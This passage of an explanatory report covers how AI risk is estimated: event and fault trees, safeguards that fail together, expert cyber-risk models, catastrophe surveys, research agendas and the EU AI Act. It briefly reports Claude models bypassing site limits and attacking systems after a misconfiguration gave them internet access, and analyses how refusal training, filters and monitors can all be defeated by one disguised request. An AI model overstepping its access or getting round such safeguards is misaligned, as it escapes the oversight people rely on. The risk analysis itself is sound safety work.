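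Software changes faster than evidence about rare failures accumulates. Waymo's cars drove 50.7 million miles between April and June 2026, nearly a fifth of their total. Waymo pools results from all software versions, and its published figures imply about 27 injury crashes in those three months, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. Better software could explain the drop, but so could a different mix of streets, or chance. At the past rate, Waymo would expect about half a serious crash per quarter. If an update doubled that rate, it would expect about one, which is too few to detect the change from a single quarter's record.

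Changes to reporting rules and safeguards also affect incident counts. In June 2025, American regulators raised the threshold for reporting crashes of automated vehicles, which can lower the count without making any car safer. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations after the October cases. This should prevent similar incidents in those evaluations by removing the opportunity for them, so a lower count next year would be weak evidence that newer models behave better.

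Finally, a system's advice can change the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a sepsis alert correctly identifies 100 patients who would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat all of them, and 60 never develop it. The hospital's record then contains 40 correct alerts and 60 apparent false alarms, so the alert looks less accurate when treatment works better. If the developer retrains the model on this record, the model may learn to predict low risk for patients like those 60 and stop raising alerts for them.

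Alerts can also make a model's predictions look more accurate than they were. If doctors order more tests after an alert, they will find more disease among the patients the model flagged. Recording which patients received treatment after an alert helps, but doctors treat the patients who worry them most, so treated and untreated patients differ in other ways.

Withholding alerts at random for some patients and comparing the groups would give the clearest evidence, but this is hard to justify once doctors believe an alert saves lives. A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by introducing the alert one ward at a time, in random order, and comparing the wards that have it with those that don't yet. With only a few wards, the comparison may be too small to detect a change in deaths.

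## Expert risk models and research agendas

A risk model maps the paths from a hazard, or source of danger, to a harm, and estimates how likely each path is and how severe the harm would be. It can include events that have not appeared in tests or incident records, because experts can describe how something might go wrong. It also covers the people, software and rules around a machine-learning model, which the model's own uncertainty estimates leave out.

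### From a wrong recommendation to an injury

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modelling into two tasks. Scenario building sets out the steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation attaches likelihoods and severities to them. They argue that both are needed, because estimates alone leave parts of the risk unexamined and decisions about trade-offs require estimates as well as scenarios.

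An event tree starts with one event and branches each time a safeguard works or fails. Suppose an AI assistant recommends drug doses a million times a year, and one recommendation in 10,000 is a tenfold overdose. Pharmacy software stops 90% of these overdoses, nurses stop 80% of those the software misses, and half of the rest cause serious injury.

| What happens to the overdose | Cases per year |
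|---|---|
| Software stops it | 90 |
| Software misses it, nurse stops it | 8 |
| Both miss it, no serious injury | 1 |
| Both miss it, serious injury | 1 |

The assistant's uncertainty can change only the starting number of overdoses. If it withheld 30 of the 100 overdoses because its uncertainty was high, injuries would fall from 1 to 0.7 a year. If the hospital tolerates at most one such injury every ten years, it needs a tenfold reduction, and a pump that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum may be a better way to achieve that than an improved confidence score.

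A fault tree works backwards from the harm to find the smallest combinations of failures that could cause it. Here an overdose seems to need three failures: the assistant recommends the wrong dose, the software misses the error, and the nurse misses it too. But if the assistant and the software both read the patient's weight from the same record, one wrong entry can make both fail, leaving only the nurse to catch the error.

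### Capability scores as inputs

Most published attempts to estimate the risks of advanced AI only measure what a model can do, for example how many hacking problems it solves. Touzet and colleagues argue that such a score is an input to a risk estimate, because harm also depends on who uses the model, against whom, and what stands in the way. They cite a formula by Wisakanto and co-authors:

chance of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance of misuse if it exists × chance of harm if misused

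Suppose a test proves that a model has a dangerous capability, so the first factor is 1. With that same test result, the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 if the other two factors are 1% and 10%, but 1 in 4 if both are 50%.

Risk can rise even when a system's score improves. Suppose a new version of the dosing assistant makes half as many overdose errors, but nurses come to trust it and miss 60% of the overdoses that reach them instead of 20%. Injuries then rise from 1 to 1.5 a year. The rare-failure estimates and agent tests described earlier can supply some of the numbers in an event tree, but somebody also has to measure how well the other safeguards work once the system is in use.

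### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a company protects a chatbot with three safeguards: training to refuse harmful requests, a filter on replies, and a monitor that reviews conversations. Each fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million uses (0.01³).

Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause that defeats all three, such as a disguised request. The shared cause then occurs in 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of uses, or 1 in 2,000. The remaining failures are independent and add less than one in a million to the probability that all three safeguards fail. Ignoring the shared cause would understate the risk by a factor of about 500.

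| Safeguards | Share of failures with a common cause | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Three, each failing 1 in 100 | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three, each failing 1 in 100 | 5% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Four, each failing 1 in 100 | 5% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Three, each failing 1 in 1,000 | 5% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Three, each failing 1 in 100 | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness adds almost no protection. Redesigning one of the safeguards to detect the disguised request would help much more.

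The shared fraction is hard to measure. If no joint failure occurs in 10,000 uses, the 3/*n* rule described earlier only limits the joint failure rate to about 3 in 10,000, so the shared fraction could still be as high as 3%.

A Bayesian network can represent this dependence in a diagram where each point is an event, each arrow shows that one event affects the chance of another, and each event has a table of probabilities. The modeller adds a point for the disguised request, with arrows to all three safeguards. The modeller can also use the network to update estimates after an observation. If an operator discovers that the filter has failed, the chance that the other two safeguards failed in the same use is about 5%, compared with 0.01% if failures were independent. One known failure is therefore a good reason to check the other safeguards immediately.

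If modellers can't identify the shared cause, they can use a copula, a mathematical function that joins separate probability distributions and describes how strongly the variables depend on each other. Touzet and colleagues note that a suitable copula can be hard to choose. The choice matters most for joint failures, which usually have little data.

### Fixed requirements and probabilities in five industries

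Touzet and colleagues compared risk modelling in five industries and concluded that each combines fixed requirements with probabilities.

| Industry | Fixed element | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand listed accidents, such as a major coolant pipe break | Estimates of how often the core would suffer damage, across thousands of scenarios |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of hazards by likelihood and severity |
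| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known software flaws | Simulated yearly losses in money |
| Finance | Banks must undergo tests against a fixed scenario, such as a severe recession | Value-at-risk and CVaR |
| Submarines | The US Navy requires verifiable evidence that the hull is watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Selective use for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

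The comparison is weakest for cybersecurity, because a severity score ranks flaws without guaranteeing that a system can survive an attack. The other four have clearer pass-or-fail elements.

The nuclear industry shows why testing against a fixed list of accidents is not enough. An American study in 1975 was the first to combine event trees and fault trees to estimate the probabilities of complex reactor accidents. Four years later, a cascade of equipment failures and human errors damaged the reactor at Three Mile Island. Analysts who tested plants against fixed accidents had struggled to predict such a sequence, but the newer method was well suited to it. Regulators now require plants to pass the fixed tests, and use probabilities to look for dangerous combinations of events that the tests omit.

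Touzet and colleagues want a similar mixture for advanced AI, and argue that the probability of some extremely severe harms must be zero. They concede that developers cannot currently guarantee this, because nobody can list every possible accident involving a general-purpose model, a model may find ways around a safety rule, and nobody can safely test a catastrophic loss of control. They therefore call for research into AI systems that engineers can prove are safe.

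Zero is a stricter standard than fixed tests in other industries meet. A reactor that passes its tests can withstand the listed accidents, but unlisted ones can still occur. Some fixed limits are also possible without understanding an AI model, such as the dose limit on the pump or a computer with no network connection. Such a limit works only if it is in place. In the attacks by Claude models described earlier, a misconfiguration gave the models internet access.

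### How much risk to tolerate

Deciding whether a system is safe enough requires both a probability of harm and a judgment about how much harm is tolerable. Touzet and colleagues describe one possible arrangement in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and regulators compare it with a limit set beforehand. They leave the choice of limit to democratic debate. Aviation also uses the principle that a company should keep reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

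A useful limit has to specify severity as well as frequency. Risk analysts often draw a curve showing the chance that losses will exceed each possible amount. Drawing several curves, for example one for each expert, is more informative because it shows a regulator how rare large losses are and how much the experts disagree, both of which a single average would hide.

Developers can also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include safety cases in their safety policies. Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot replace a risk model, because its writer looks for enough evidence to support a claim of safety and does not have to explore every path to harm. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias and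 would work better if their writers tried to show that the system was unsafe.

It is difficult to put a probability on a safety case because small doubts about many claims can add up to a large doubt about the whole. An agent's long runs and risk models with many uncertain steps raise the same difficulty. A risk model can support a safety case by providing evidence that the developer has looked for the main hazards.

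### A risk model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of how AI could increase the harm from cyberattacks. The attackers range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states conducting espionage. Each model estimates

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

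The chance of success is itself a product, because the attacker has to complete several steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code. Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without useful AI, from past attacks, published statistics and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had AI of a given ability.

Two sets of tasks were used to measure AI ability. Cybench contains 40 problems of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws. Experts saw a task and estimated, for example, how often a particular attack step would succeed if attackers had AI that could solve that task. These estimates turn a test score into an input to the loss calculation.

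Human experts made these estimates for only one model, in which a criminal group of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. A full set required 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty.

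A computer then simulated the yearly loss many times, each time picking one expert at random and drawing all the factors from that expert's ranges. This keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. If a run mixed experts, lower estimates from other experts would partly offset the high ones.

For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. They tested this method on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

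In seven of the nine models, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected loss. It reduced the loss in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues suggest two reasons for these reductions. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers, and they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average, so part of the apparent reduction may come from how the simulated experts state uncertainty. AI has advanced considerably since then, so these results do not describe the current risk.

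The human experts' uncertainty was also very lopsided. More than three-quarters of the simulated results were below the average increase in risk, because a minority of very high values pulled the average up.

### Experts' estimates of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk over the five years to late 2030. They answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing others' ratings and reasons. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table shows the average estimates for four of the risks.

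| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, current practices (95% interval) | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under current practices. Saeri and colleagues say that a 10% chance over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks.

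The intervals show how precisely the study measured the experts' average opinion. They do not account for the experts being wrong as a group, and Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but for much worse catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths. The survey's two measures of catastrophe differ greatly in severity, since a $100 billion loss may involve no deaths.

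The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and it cannot be calculated from their answers because it depends on how the risks are related. For 18 risks with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they all had the same single cause. Unlike the cyberattack models, the survey does not map the steps that lead to harm, so it cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

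### The dispute over the numbers

Critics can point to how little evidence supports such estimates. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attackers reveal little and mostly describe their successes, while victims often keep attacks secret. The researchers also leave most of defenders' possible responses out of their models and assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards. The models cannot cover completely new kinds of attack, so a similar model would probably have missed the attack on Hugging Face.

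The experts also disagreed, and some seemed not to know when they were likely to be wrong. An expert whose estimates differ from everyone else's has reason to give wide ranges, so Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and their distance from the group average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

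Multiplying uncertain factors compounds the uncertainty. If each of the four factors in the loss formula could be double or half its true value, the result could be 16 times too high or too low. Murray and colleagues found that all four contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so better data on any one of them would not resolve it. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, even numbers of doubtful accuracy.

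Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates together. Two experts who both call a risk "high" may not notice that one expects ten times as many attackers as the other. Murray and colleagues also point out that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop rigorous methods. For now, they advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and recommend using the models mainly for comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first.

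This is a good argument for building the models, but a weaker one for using them to license AI systems. A regulator with a fixed limit needs to know the absolute level of risk. If estimates from human and simulated experts differ by a factor of ten, the choice of experts could decide whether a system passes. Even comparisons are unreliable when the estimation method can turn an increase in risk into a decrease. Nuclear engineers also had test results and failure records for individual components, which stayed relevant because reactors change slowly.

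Another limitation of the cyberattack models is that they show how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly loss, but not how likely a year with several times that loss is. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme damage separately, because people find it hard to allow for rare disasters when they estimate an average. A regulator who wanted to limit CVaR would first need that separate model of extreme damage.

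### Four research agendas

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and the drug company Roche held workshops in 2022 and 2023 on measuring the uncertainty of AI predictions for individual people. *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025) describes eight challenges drawn from these workshops.

| Challenge | Open problem |
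|---|---|
| Individual predictions | Moving from guarantees for groups towards guarantees for one person |
| Data at different scales | Combining, for example, a person's genetic tests with environmental data for a whole postcode |
| Several types of data | Measuring uncertainty for people who lack a scan or test that others have had |
| Explanations | Using uncertainty to make decisions about individuals easier for non-specialists to understand |
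| Monitoring | Tracking uncertainty for individuals in real time as conditions change |
| Missing data | Identifying in advance the groups whose data are systematically missing |
| Fair decisions | Making uncertainty estimates work fairly across groups |
| Generative AI | Matching the permitted uncertainty to the use, from poetry to synthetic medical data |

Several of these challenges arise because some groups are underrepresented in the data. For example, 86% of the data in genomic studies come from people of European ancestry, so scores that predict disease from genes work less well for everyone else. Better statistics can reveal the extra uncertainty, but reducing it requires more data from these groups.

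In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries set out an agenda for certification, the process of showing that a system meets safety requirements. They list seven challenges: assessing probabilities of failure, resilience, specifying what the system should do, data quality and representativeness, explainability, robustness and verification. They consider only systems that learn from labelled examples and do not keep learning during operation, which makes certification more manageable. They also leave out cybersecurity.

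A third agenda consists of the open problems for agents described earlier, listed by Lin and colleagues and by Oh and colleagues. In a fourth, Touzet and colleagues call for better-calibrated expert judgement, better methods for dependence and tail risk, and evidence linking laboratory tests to real-world harm. They also want decisions on responsibility and tolerable risk, and research into provably safe AI.

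All four agendas treat the difference between test conditions and actual use as a central problem. Chakraborti and colleagues want better monitoring, Delseny and colleagues want representative data, and Lin and colleagues want a public collection of agent runs from different fields. Touzet and colleagues want to know what a test score implies about real harm.

The research agendas differ in what they count as a failure. None of the eight challenges from the Turing workshops concerns agents or rare, very large losses. The certification agenda deals mainly with individual components, although accidents often arise from interactions between them. The measures tested on agents give every failed run the same weight. The three priorities of Touzet and colleagues omit differences in risk between individuals or groups.

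Combining these approaches would be a useful research project. In the dosing example, the rate of one overdose in 10,000 is an average. If most overdoses affect children, and nurses find errors in children's doses harder to spot, the event tree will underestimate the number of injuries. Researchers could build separate branches for different groups, use methods like conformal prediction to find where errors are concentrated, and measure how well the safeguards work for each group.

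### Legal requirements and standards

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to identify and estimate the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse. Developers must test these systems against metrics and probability thresholds chosen beforehand, ensure an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and state that accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no general figure for appropriate accuracy or acceptable risk, and does not explicitly require an uncertainty estimate with each prediction.

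Most of these duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in eight listed areas, including credit scoring and law enforcement. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight in the eight areas stay the same. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment mostly provided extra time.

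The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are further along. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The accompanying voluntary Code of Practice calls on signatories to model systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product-safety standards build, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. ISO 31000, a risk-management guide for organisations, defines it more broadly, to include good outcomes as well as bad ones. Neither sets a tolerable level of risk for AI, so two developers could follow the same guidance and accept very different chances of the same harm.
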